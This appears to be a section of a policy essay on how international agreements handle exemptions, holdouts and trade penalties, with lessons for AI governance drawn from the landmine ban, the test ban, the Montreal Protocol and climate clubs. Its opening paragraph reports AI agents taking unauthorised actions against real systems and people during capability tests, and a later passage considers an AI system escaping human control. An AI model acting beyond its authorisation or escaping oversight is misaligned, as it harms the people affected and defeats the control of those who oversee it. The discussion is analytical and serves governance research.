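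Harm can also occur before anyone decides what an AI system will be used for. Schwab and colleagues describe accounts, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers, of AI agents taking unauthorised actions against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded 19 such events across ten evaluation runs. A similar failure would be no less dangerous under an exemption for research or defence.

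### Agreements that cover only civilian AI

Some proposals include the military exemption from the start. Trager, Harack, Reuel and others (2023) propose an international body that would certify whether countries enforce minimum standards for civilian AI. Participating countries could restrict trade in AI products and specialised chips with countries that fail certification. They define civilian AI as all AI except systems built under the direct authority of a state for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work.

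Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, gives three main reasons to begin with civilian AI. Civilian developers appear to be ahead of military ones, governments can regulate them now, and arms control is slow and difficult. International bodies already set standards for civil aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering, so negotiators would have models to copy. Harack adds that the arrangement would not need a treaty and could lay the groundwork for rules on military AI.

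As long as private companies lead, such an agreement would cover most of the dangerous work. But a state could avoid the standards by placing a company's most advanced project under military authority, with the same staff and data centres. The project would then be exempt, although its hazard had not changed. The definition sets no limit on the size of an exempt programme.

Trager also co-wrote the 2024 article with Emery-Xu, which makes much the same objection. The article predicts that civilian rules will help with privacy, human rights and the safety of commercial systems, but concludes that they would not stop a military AI race. This is consistent with the earlier proposal, which treats civilian regulation as one part of a wider effort. The risk is that governments will stop after the easier part, as they did for decades after the Partial Test Ban.

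Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that rules are harder to enforce when they separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of computing power. They expect inspectors to find breaches more easily if an agreement bans a whole simple category, such as all computing above a set scale. The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written by American officials and scientists, reached a similar conclusion about nuclear energy. It argued that endless disputes over permitted uses would doom a system based on inspection, and proposed that an international authority own the dangerous activities instead.

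### One exempt international project

Several AI proposals revive that idea. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Everyone else would stop developing the most advanced AI, and the consortium's member states would share the benefits.

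Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss a broader version, which they call an International Monopoly. Only one organisation could carry out large training runs, so inspectors would not have to work out what each country's runs were for. If the organisation controlled the supply of advanced chips or built up a large enough lead, rivals might decide that catching up was hopeless. Its scientists could also work more slowly without a close competitor. The exempt project would offer governments a partial substitute for the national programmes they gave up.

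An international project exempt from a restriction on very large training runs would be easy to identify, and its charter could limit its size. Critics argue that the restriction makes sense only if developers do not know how to carry out these runs safely. If so, an international team does not know either, and a system that escapes its control could harm everyone just as badly. If the runs are safe, governments will ask why they cannot conduct their own.

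The strength of this objection depends on where the danger comes from. If each of ten rival projects has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, as in the earlier example, closing nine of them lowers the total risk from about 65 percent to 10 percent, and perhaps further if the remaining project has time to be careful. The exemption is then far better than an open race. But if current methods would give any project a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, closing nine of them barely helps, and the exempt project should stop too, at least until researchers find safer methods.

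A monopoly has political risks even if the technology is safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that the organisation could seize power itself, or that a few states could capture it and exclude the rest. They expect countries in the Global South to be especially reluctant to trust it. They suggest requiring several major powers to approve each training run with separate digital keys, or placing the data centre where any of those powers could destroy it. Neither measure would help much if someone copied the finished model and took it elsewhere. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms, and each kept its own programme.

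## Granting an exemption or losing a participant

The Partial Test Ban exempted underground tests so that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would sign it. Negotiators often have to choose whether to weaken a rule until a reluctant state accepts it or keep the rule strict and leave that state out. Political scientists describe this choice as a trade-off between an agreement's depth (how far it makes states change their behaviour) and its breadth (how many states it binds).

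Suppose 40 states would accept a treaty that required each to cut emissions by 50 units, while 150 would accept one that required a cut of only 10. The strict treaty would remove 2,000 units and the weak one 1,500, so the strict treaty is better even though 110 states stay out of it.

Leakage can reverse that ranking. If outside states emit 30 more units for every 100 that the members cut, the strict treaty removes only 1,400. If we assume that the weak treaty has no leakage, because it leaves few states outside, it removes more than the strict treaty whenever the strict treaty's leakage exceeds 25 percent. The estimates of carbon leakage that Chen and colleagues collected vary widely enough that either treaty could remove more.

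For a weakest-link risk, suppose each of the 150 states has one laboratory with a 1 percent chance of releasing a deadly pathogen. If 40 states close theirs, the chance of at least one release is still 67 percent. If all 150 instead adopt a weaker rule on locks and training that cuts the chance at each laboratory to 0.1 percent, the overall chance falls to 14 percent. But if the weaker rule only cuts the chance at each laboratory to 0.8 percent, the overall chance is 70 percent, and closing 40 laboratories would have been slightly better. And if most of the danger came from one careless laboratory, a strict treaty that its government refused to join would achieve very little.

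### Does breadth have to cost depth?

The standard argument that broader membership makes an agreement shallower comes from a 1998 model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, sets it out with eleven states, ranked by how much each wants to pollute. The members vote on a single limit for everyone, and the middle member's preference wins. Say the states want to emit 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 110 units. The limit is 60 if they all join, but 30 if only the five cleanest do.

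A treaty with a stricter limit can cut total emissions by less. With these numbers, the five-state treaty removes 30 units, because only two of its members were above the limit, while the eleven-state treaty removes 150. But the eleven-state treaty requires the dirtiest state to cut 50 units, and that state can refuse to sign. Gilligan points out that states that lose a vote on a treaty can opt out, unlike districts that lose a vote in a national legislature.

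Gilligan traces the trade-off to the assumption that every member must accept the same policy. He replaces the vote with bargaining. One state proposes the members and a separate limit for each, and if any invited state refuses, another round begins. A reluctant state can then join on easy terms without loosening the limits on others. The trade-off disappears, and a broader agreement can even be deeper, presumably because the others gain from each newcomer's cut and will cut more in return. In the opening example, 40 states could cut 50 units each while the other 110 cut 10 each, for a total of 3,100.

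Gilligan cites the Montreal and Kyoto protocols as agreements that did not hold all their members to the same level of emissions. Kyoto's exemption for developing countries kept China and India in the protocol, but it was also one reason the United States stayed out. In July 1997, before the negotiations ended, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries without also setting them for developing ones.

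Tailored terms have other drawbacks. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, note that offering every state the same agreement wastes incentives, because states differ in how burdensome they find compliance, but that separate deals require much more negotiation. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off between breadth and depth exists when a large group first negotiates a trade agreement, but expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the debate too simple, because depth has several dimensions, such as how specific the obligations are. One dimension of a treaty's depth might deter states while another does not.

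Gilligan's solution works best for harms that can be reduced by degrees. It is harder to apply to a ban on a weapon, because a state with a lighter duty keeps the weapon.

### The Korean exception

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged other governments to agree by the end of 1997 on a clear ban on antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person touches them or comes close. The usual forum for such talks, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, works by consensus, so any member can block a treaty there. Axworthy's supporters negotiated outside it. According to Velin's *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (1997), their final conference, in Oslo in September 1997, required only a two-thirds majority.

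The United States joined the talks late and, according to Garamone (1997), asked for two main concessions: a nine-year transition and an exception for the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea. The draft already gave parties ten years to clear mined land, so The Spokesman-Review calculated that the transition could have delayed full compliance by as much as 19 years. Velin reports that the Americans also wanted to keep an anti-tank system that scatters antipersonnel mines around the anti-tank ones, and to be able to withdraw from the treaty if attacked.

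President Bill Clinton defended these requests in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997). He said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of one million, only 27 miles from Seoul, and that mines would slow an attack until reinforcements arrived. He distinguished these minefields, which were clearly marked and in a zone with no villages, from the mines maiming children in Angola and Cambodia.

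The conference refused the American proposals. African states made up about a third of the participants, enough to deny the proposals a two-thirds majority, and several had badly mined land. Delegates also told Velin that China and Russia would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future. Weakening the text would therefore have gained one major military power at most. The United States pulled out on the last working day. Salon (1997) quoted Axworthy as saying "We were not prepared to pay any price" for an American signature.

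An exception for Korea would probably have led to requests for more exceptions. Venezuela had wanted to keep the right to use mines in exceptional situations, and Kuwait complained that the text did not address the security needs of some countries.

The finished treaty contains exemptions, but they are the same for every party. Parties may keep a small number of mines for training in clearance, and they get four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten years, with possible extensions, to clear their land. Anti-tank mines remain legal. The treaty allows no reservations, so a state could not join with an exception for Korea.

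### What the ban achieved without the main producers

The landmine ban treaty came into force in March 1999. The Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* had listed Russia, China, India, Pakistan, both Koreas, Greece and Turkey among the countries missing from the negotiations. Greece and Turkey later joined, but the others and the United States have not.

The treaty's clearest success is in reducing stockpiles. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the latest yearly survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, reports that 94 parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and that 157 of the 162 parties say they have no stockpile. About 32 parties have cleared all the mined land they knew of.

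Production has shrunk too. More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines. The survey now lists 15 states outside the treaty that make them or have kept the option to, and only India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively producing or developing them. The treaty did not cause all of the decline in trade, because some of it started earlier. The United States, for example, suspended its exports in 1992.

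Casualties are the hardest part of the record to judge. Clinton estimated in 1997 that mines killed or maimed more than 25,000 people a year, while the survey recorded 6,929 casualties in 2025. The first number is a rough estimate and the second counts only recorded cases, including victims of other leftover explosives, so the difference between them doesn't measure the treaty's effect. The recent trend is bad, with the 2025 total the highest since 2020. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the previous edition of the survey, found that casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines had tripled between 2020 and 2024.

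About half of the casualties recorded in 2025 occurred in Myanmar and Syria, which are outside the treaty. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the survey began in 1999. In Syria, many of the victims were refugees returning to land that was already mined. The danger from a mine is mostly local, so the ban can protect people in Mozambique even if Myanmar ignores it. Absent states therefore do less damage here than they would with a weakest-link risk.

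Some states outside the treaty also changed their behaviour. ICBL (2016), the campaign behind the survey, reports that Russia said in 2010 it had destroyed 10 million mines, that Morocco claims to comply without having joined, and that China put its stockpile at 5 million. Campaigners had earlier put it at 110 million, but that was an outside estimate, so destruction may not account for the whole difference.

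The United States went furthest. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), it was the largest funder of mine clearance, made no new antipersonnel mines and, until 2024, sent none abroad. Abramson records only one American use after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002. Clinton had banned long-lasting mines outside Korea 18 months before the Oslo conference, so the treaty may have reinforced a change that had begun without it.

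This restraint was easy to reverse because it was voluntary. President Joe Biden sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the policy that had limited American use to Korea. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in 2022.

Although the Korean exception was refused, the United States behaved for about 25 years much as an exempt member would have, and the ban stayed simple. The refusal has looked less clearly right since 2024, when Washington agreed to send mines to Ukraine. Under the exception, American restraint outside Korea would have been a legal duty, and Washington could not have sent the mines without breaking or leaving the treaty. But granting it would also have given every other government with a dangerous border grounds to ask for an exception of its own.

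### Five withdrawals

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. Their exits took effect between December 2025 and February 2026 and were the first in the treaty's history. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said the security situation in their region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed freedom to use new weapons. Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for one.

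ICBL-CMC reports that in January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, with their commander arguing that antipersonnel mines work poorly against armoured units and that other weapons were more effective. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that the country could be defended without leaving the treaty. The Finnish military had said in 2022 that such mines were not a critical capability. The governments may since have received different advice, and Finland did not publish its 2025 review, but the military case for withdrawal is weaker than the ministers suggested.

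The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, more than a quarter of the total that the treaty's parties have destroyed. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies. Finland plans to start making a million mines in 2028.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he was gravely concerned. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the African Group and at least 22 parties also objected. These parties included Norway, which also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the parties expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. The remaining parties announced no penalty.

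Ukraine could not leave the treaty as the five states did, because a state that is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the conflict ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The parties replied that the treaty does not permit suspension. Ukraine has continued to make and use mines, including some that it drops from drones. The withdrawal rule was meant to keep states from abandoning the ban when it matters most, but it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave while still at peace.

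Lebanon, by contrast, joined the Mine Ban Treaty during a conflict, on 1 May 2026, after years of citing its security situation as an obstacle, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026).

The withdrawals show that a treaty with many members can still be vulnerable if a major military power stays outside it. Russia's absence did little harm to the treaty in Europe while Russia's neighbours felt safe. After Russia invaded Ukraine, they compared their own obligations with Russia's freedom and left. A weaker treaty that allowed, for instance, marked minefields on threatened borders might have kept them, but it would also have permitted many of the mines that Poland now plans to buy from the start.

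### The test ban and its 44 vetoes

The Mine Ban Treaty needed ratification by any 40 states to come into force, so no single state could delay it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear technology and took part in the negotiations. This rule protects each nuclear power from being bound while a rival remains free to test, but it also lets any of the 44 prevent the treaty from coming into force.

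If each of the 44 states had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would do so would be about 10 percent. At 99 percent each, it would be 64 percent. In practice their decisions are linked. Pakistan, for example, has long been unwilling to join before India. India resented being named and blocked consensus in the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996, partly over the requirement that all 44 ratify. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, a federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, describes this as an unusual way to adopt a disarmament treaty.

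Thirty years later, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified, according to *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026). Nine of the 44 ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

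In the free-riding models, a rule that requires every state to join can work because any one state's refusal would block the treaty. This holds only if every state prefers the full treaty to none. A government that wants to keep the option of testing loses nothing by refusing, and can cite the other eight states as its excuse.

Testing has nearly stopped anyway. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and have carried out fewer than a dozen since, six of them by North Korea, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US* (2026). The treaty accounts for only part of the decline. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped by 1992, before negotiators had a text. France and China stopped in 1996, as the treaty was being completed. By then the older nuclear powers could maintain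 their warheads without explosions, so they gave up less than a newcomer would.

The treaty still set a common standard for this restraint and provided a way to check it. Its organisation runs a worldwide monitoring network, which its head, Robert Floyd, says can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion. Each power can therefore see whether the others have tested and has less reason to test out of fear. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty comes into force, so they cannot yet be used when one state accuses another of tests too small for the network to confirm.

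Such accusations are now the main threat. In late 2025 President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny, and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, replied that Russia would resume only if the United States did so first. In August 2026 Guterres was still urging the nuclear-armed states to maintain their pauses. Floyd suggests that China, Russia and the United States should ratify together, which would remove each one's fear of being bound alone, though six of the 44 states would still have to be persuaded.

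## Making it costly to stay outside

A state that stays out of the Mine Ban Treaty or the test ban faces no economic penalty. Some other agreements impose one through *trade measures*, which restrict imports from outside states or exports to them. In the free-riding example of 100 states, a state's restraint costs it 10 and benefits every state, itself included, by 3, so a state is 7 better off outside a large agreement than inside it. If staying outside also meant a trade loss of more than 7, the state would be better off joining.

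### Tipping points

Suppose each member's trade measures cost an outside state 0.1. The total penalty then grows with the number of members.

| States already in the agreement | An outside state gets by staying out | It gets by joining |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 145 | 143 |
| 70 | 203 | 203 |
| 71 | 205.9 | 206 |
| 99 | 287.1 | 290 |

With 50 members the penalty is only 5, so a state still does better by staying out. At 70 members an outside state has no preference, and from 71 onwards it does better by joining. Each state that joins raises the penalty on those still outside, so all of them join. Below 70, membership shrinks. In a group of 60, a member gets 170 by staying and 171.1 by leaving, and departures would continue until only the stable group of four was left.

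The 70-member mark is a *tipping point*. Barrett observes that in a treaty with trade penalties, restraint is still a prisoner's dilemma, but joining becomes a coordination problem, in which each state wants to do what most others do. Penalties need not be tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, give the example of MARPOL, the agreement on oil pollution from ships. Coastal states had a reason to turn away tankers that did not meet MARPOL's design standard, which made the standard more attractive to everyone else.

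A treaty can get past the tipping point with a minimum-participation clause that postpones both the restraint and the trade measures until 71 states have ratified. A state that ratifies early then risks nothing, and the other 29 have a reason to join. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of sanctions combined with such a clause may sustain full cooperation. If every state joins, members never restrict trade, because there is no one outside to restrict it with.

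The threat has to be credible, however, and trade usually benefits both sides. If each member loses 0.05 by refusing to trade with an outside state, members would rather go on trading, and the outside state will expect them to. Leakage can make a ban worthwhile. Suppose that without a ban the outside state would expand its polluting exports and do each member 0.08 of damage. A ban that prevents this leaves each member 0.03 better off, so members would want to impose it. Leakage therefore weakens a small group's efforts but can give a larger group a motive to penalise outsiders, which Barrett calls ironic.

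### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans, insulating foam and cleaning solvents. The protocol could not take effect until at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. It took effect in January 1989.

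UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* of the Montreal Protocol required parties to ban imports of the main CFCs from states outside the treaty starting in January 1990, and exports to them starting in January 1993. Parties also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and stop importing them from those states. They promised to discourage exports to those states of the technology for making CFCs and to give no new subsidies for such exports. These limits did not apply to equipment for recycling CFCs or developing substitutes.

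The trade restrictions in Article 4 depend on which controls a state has accepted or follows, not only on whether it has joined. An outside state can keep trading if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the controls and has reported its data. A party that has not accepted the controls on a gas counts as an outside state for that gas. Without that rule, a party could have rejected each later amendment and gone on trading freely in the gases those amendments covered.

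The negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. According to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, experts judged this impracticable and the parties never adopted it. He adds that the protocol limits both each party's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A party therefore could not meet its target by closing its own factories and importing the same gas.

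### Ten extra years, with help to pay

Rich countries had to stop producing and consuming new CFCs by the end of 1995, with narrow exemptions. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person had a ten-year grace period. They had to freeze their consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010.

Many developing countries used more CFCs while they were exempt. China's consumption roughly doubled between 1986 and the mid-1990s as more households bought refrigerators. But rich countries cut their use from about 0.9 million tonnes in 1986, out of 1.1 million worldwide, to about 7,000 tonnes by 2001. World consumption had by then dropped to about 110,000 tonnes, so the growth in developing countries offset only a small part of the reduction elsewhere. The exemption also led to smuggling into rich countries, because producers in Russia and the developing world could still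 make CFCs legally.

China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, only after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett argues that the fund made the trade threat fair, since it would otherwise be hard to justify punishing a poor country for refusing an expense that mainly benefited others.

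Since 1992 a separate exemption has let the parties allow new production for essential uses, which are those that are necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and have no feasible alternative. A government must request a quantity, a technical panel reviews the request, and the parties decide. Most of the CFCs produced under this exemption went into asthma inhalers. As companies developed other propellants, the quantities declined, and the last inhaler exemptions ended in the mid-2010s.

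The similar exemption for methyl bromide, a pesticide, was much looser at first. For 2005, when rich countries were supposed to stop using it, the parties allowed the United States more than a third of its 1991 consumption, largely for strawberry and tomato growers. That amount also shrank over the following decade. In both cases an exempt tonne did the same damage as a banned one, but the parties decided how many tonnes to exempt and had to renew the exemptions for them to continue.

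### What the protocol prevented

In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty, in which production of ozone-destroying gases grew by 3 percent a year. The simulated world had 17 percent less ozone in 2020 than in 1980, and 67 percent less by 2065. By 2060, summer sunburning radiation in the northern mid-latitudes had more than doubled. In the real world, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the globe by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

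The simulation shows how dangerous the gases were, but the gap between the two worlds overstates what the treaty achieved. In Newman's scenario, governments do nothing through decades of rising skin cancer, but some had begun to act before 1987. The United States, for example, banned most CFC aerosols in the late 1970s.

The ban on trade with outside states could not prevent the most serious known breach of the treaty, because it happened in China, which was a party. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US government's atmospheric agency, and colleagues reported that world emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make foam, had risen by about a quarter after 2012, although reported production was near zero. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and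 Hebei. Nobody has fully accounted for the rest. After the Chinese government tightened enforcement, emissions from the region returned to about their earlier level by 2019.

### Did the trade ban make the difference?

Several things made the ozone problem unusually easy to solve. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and were best placed to sell the replacements. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* also points to scientific agreement about the cause and to a harm, skin cancer, that the public could easily understand.

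A 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which Barrett cites in FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, supports his point that rich countries would have wanted a ban even on their own. The agency put the benefit to the United States of taking part at about $3.6 trillion and the cost at $21 billion. Even if no other country had acted, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion. Barrett concluded that the protocol might not have achieved much more than countries would have done anyway.

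By 2008 he had changed his view, writing that the treaty itself had made a huge difference and that the problem looks easy only in hindsight. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to. Self-interest explains why the United States would cut its own consumption, but not why states with less at stake joined, or why CFC factories did not move to them. South Korea, for example, was expanding its CFC production in the 1980s, but it joined in 1992, when staying out threatened its exports of refrigerators and air-conditioned cars.

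There is also some statistical evidence for this explanation. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Wagner, who found that early adoption by some countries caused others to follow because of the trade restriction, as the tipping model predicts. Every UN member eventually ratified, so the parties hardly had to use the ban. When Russia threatened not to comply in the 1990s, they hinted at using it, and Barrett says the hint worked.

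The protocol therefore had advantages that few other agreements share. Cheap substitutes lowered c, and private benefits raised b for the rich countries. The remaining gap between c and b was small enough that a fund and the threat of a trade ban seem to have closed it.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The gap is much wider for carbon dioxide. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) asked how large a trade penalty would have to be to close it. Members of his proposed club agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can reach with a tax, a permit scheme or both. They then charge a uniform tariff on all imports from outside states, regardless of how they were made.

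He argues that a tariff on carbon content alone would be too weak, because most emissions do not come from making traded goods. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so such a tariff would barely affect the country's coal-fired power stations. The uniform tariff is meant to make states join, and its size reflects the harm done by all of an outside state's emissions.

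Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions, each pursuing its own economic interest. He tested 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent. In every version he set the carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions, so the versions with higher prices also assume that each tonne does more damage.

| Carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if all join | Result |
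|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Full participation with tariffs of 2 percent or more |
| $25 | 18% | Full participation with tariffs of 2 percent or more |
| $50 | 36% | More than 90 percent of the possible gain with tariffs of 5 percent or more |
| $100 | 72% | Incomplete participation even with a 10 percent tariff |

Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. Nordhaus also ran the model with the rich countries that had accepted Kyoto targets as the initial members, and that group collapsed every time without penalties.

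In his example of the American decision, the carbon price is $25 and all the other rich countries have joined. Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside, but with a 4 percent tariff it is $44.1 billion better off inside. Most of that change comes from the tariffs it would collect as a member. A large importer can shift part of the cost of a small tariff onto foreign sellers, so in the model members gain by imposing the tariff, which makes the threat credible.

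The club fails at $100 because the cost of membership rises much faster than the penalty for staying out. If emission cuts grow in proportion to the carbon price, their cost grows with its square, so a price four times as high makes them about sixteen times as expensive, while the damage from a given tariff stays the same. At moderate tariffs, so few regions joined the $100 club that it even produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 club. A penalty changes the point at which the trade-off between depth and breadth becomes a problem, but does not remove it.

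*Dynamic climate clubs* (Nordhaus, 2021) extends the analysis to many periods and concludes that deep emissions cuts require both trade penalties and rapid progress in clean technology. The Montreal Protocol had trade penalties and benefited from rapid progress in substitute technologies.

### Retaliation, trade law and fairness

Nordhaus assumes that every country agrees in advance not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that this promise is not credible, because governments keep their tariffs low only to stop others from raising theirs. In the 100-state example, suppose each outside state retaliates by doing the same 0.1 of damage to every member. A state that joins then loses trade with those still outside, so the tipping point rises from 70 members to about 85. If each state's measures did only 0.05 of damage to each state on the other side, the last state would not gain by joining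 even if the other 99 were already members.

Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the idea in a laboratory, comparing two rules. Under the first, any one player could link trade to the shared problem. Under the second, which works like a minimum-participation clause, the link took effect only after enough players to reach the tipping point had voted for it. Groups attempted the link less often under the second rule, but they coordinated successfully more often and did better overall.

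Modelling summarised by Altiorem, a library of research on sustainable finance, suggests that retaliatory tariffs could cancel the welfare gains from a large climate coalition. It also finds that a coalition is unlikely to hold together without both the United States and Europe, because the tariff threat depends on their large import markets. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models a complete embargo instead. It finds that an embargo sometimes stabilises a global agreement, but can also be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on how much countries differ.

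Trade law is another obstacle. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from discriminating between one another's goods. The Montreal trade ban may breach those rules, but no country has complained about it. A uniform climate tariff would certainly provoke complaints. Nordhaus therefore wants governments to amend trade law first, to permit the tariff and prohibit retaliation. But WTO members normally decide by consensus, so the states the tariff targets could block the amendment.

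Barrett objects on grounds of legitimacy. Somebody would have to decide what each country owes and how severely to punish it, and he warns that blunt restrictions in support of an unfair agreement might only start a trade war. Countries want very different things from such an agreement. Nordhaus estimates that when worldwide damage is $25 a tonne, the European Union would prefer a carbon price of $38, China $14 and South Africa $9. He would exempt the poorest countries until they reach middle income. In his model, even the regions that stay out usually prefer a club with modest tariffs to no club, because they benefit from everyone else's cuts, but it would be difficult to persuade a government of this when its exports had just become more expensive.

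Nordhaus considers the danger to the trading system serious, and offers the club as an extended example, not a treaty proposal. He also leaves out any threshold beyond which damage becomes catastrophic, so his results apply to harms that accumulate steadily and are of little help in assessing weakest-link risks.

### The EU's carbon border charge

The European Union has adopted the narrower measure that Nordhaus thought too weak. Under its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity must buy certificates for the emissions released in producing these goods. The certificate price follows the price of permits in the EU's trading system, and importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. The EU designed the charge to prevent leakage as it phases out free permits for its own industries by 2034.

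From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. The charge applies to goods imported from January 2026, but certificate sales are not due to begin until 2027, and the first year's charge covers only a small fraction of emissions. It is too early to measure the effect on trade or emissions.

Governments have already responded, however. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to create its own carbon market. China extended its national market to steel, cement and aluminium in the same year. The deduction gives both governments a reason to collect the money themselves instead of leaving it to the EU. But China had planned the expansion for years, so the charge probably affected the timing more than the decision to expand.

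India has called the charge unfair to developing countries, and Russia began a WTO dispute over it in May 2025. Exporters may avoid much of the charge without lowering emissions by sending their cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere.

### Chemical exports and bank payments

The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with outside states according to how dangerous a chemical is. Parties may never send them nerve agents, mustard gas or the other chemicals on the convention's first list. Since April 2000 the convention has also barred parties from trading chemicals on the second list with outside states. These include thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Before a party exports chemicals on the third list, which industry uses in bulk, the outside state's government must certify that the buyer will use them only for permitted purposes.

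The prospect of these trade bans helped to bring the United States into the Chemical Weapons Convention. American chemical companies made their money from civilian products and had no weapons programme to defend. They estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out, and they lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, five days before it came into force.

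The bans have done less to persuade governments that stay out for military reasons. Israel, Egypt and North Korea are still not parties. Syria also stayed out until 2013, when it joined after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. Losing access to a few chemicals matters little to a government that believes it needs the weapons. But the trade ban still makes a weapon harder for such a state to build, which a tariff would not do.

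The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), one of the bodies that AI proposals take as a model, has no treaty. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and it now also covers the financing of terrorism. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed themselves to its standards. Three times a year it updates two public lists. The "grey list" is for places that have agreed to fix weaknesses under closer monitoring, and the "black list" is for those the FATF considers most dangerous. The FATF asks its members to take measures against places on the black list.

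Banks do most of the enforcing. A bank that deals with customers in a listed country has to carry out more checks and risks a fine if it misses something, so it may raise its charges or withdraw. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cuts the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to outlaw the financing of terrorism. Because banks act to protect themselves, FATF members do not have to agree on a punishment each time.

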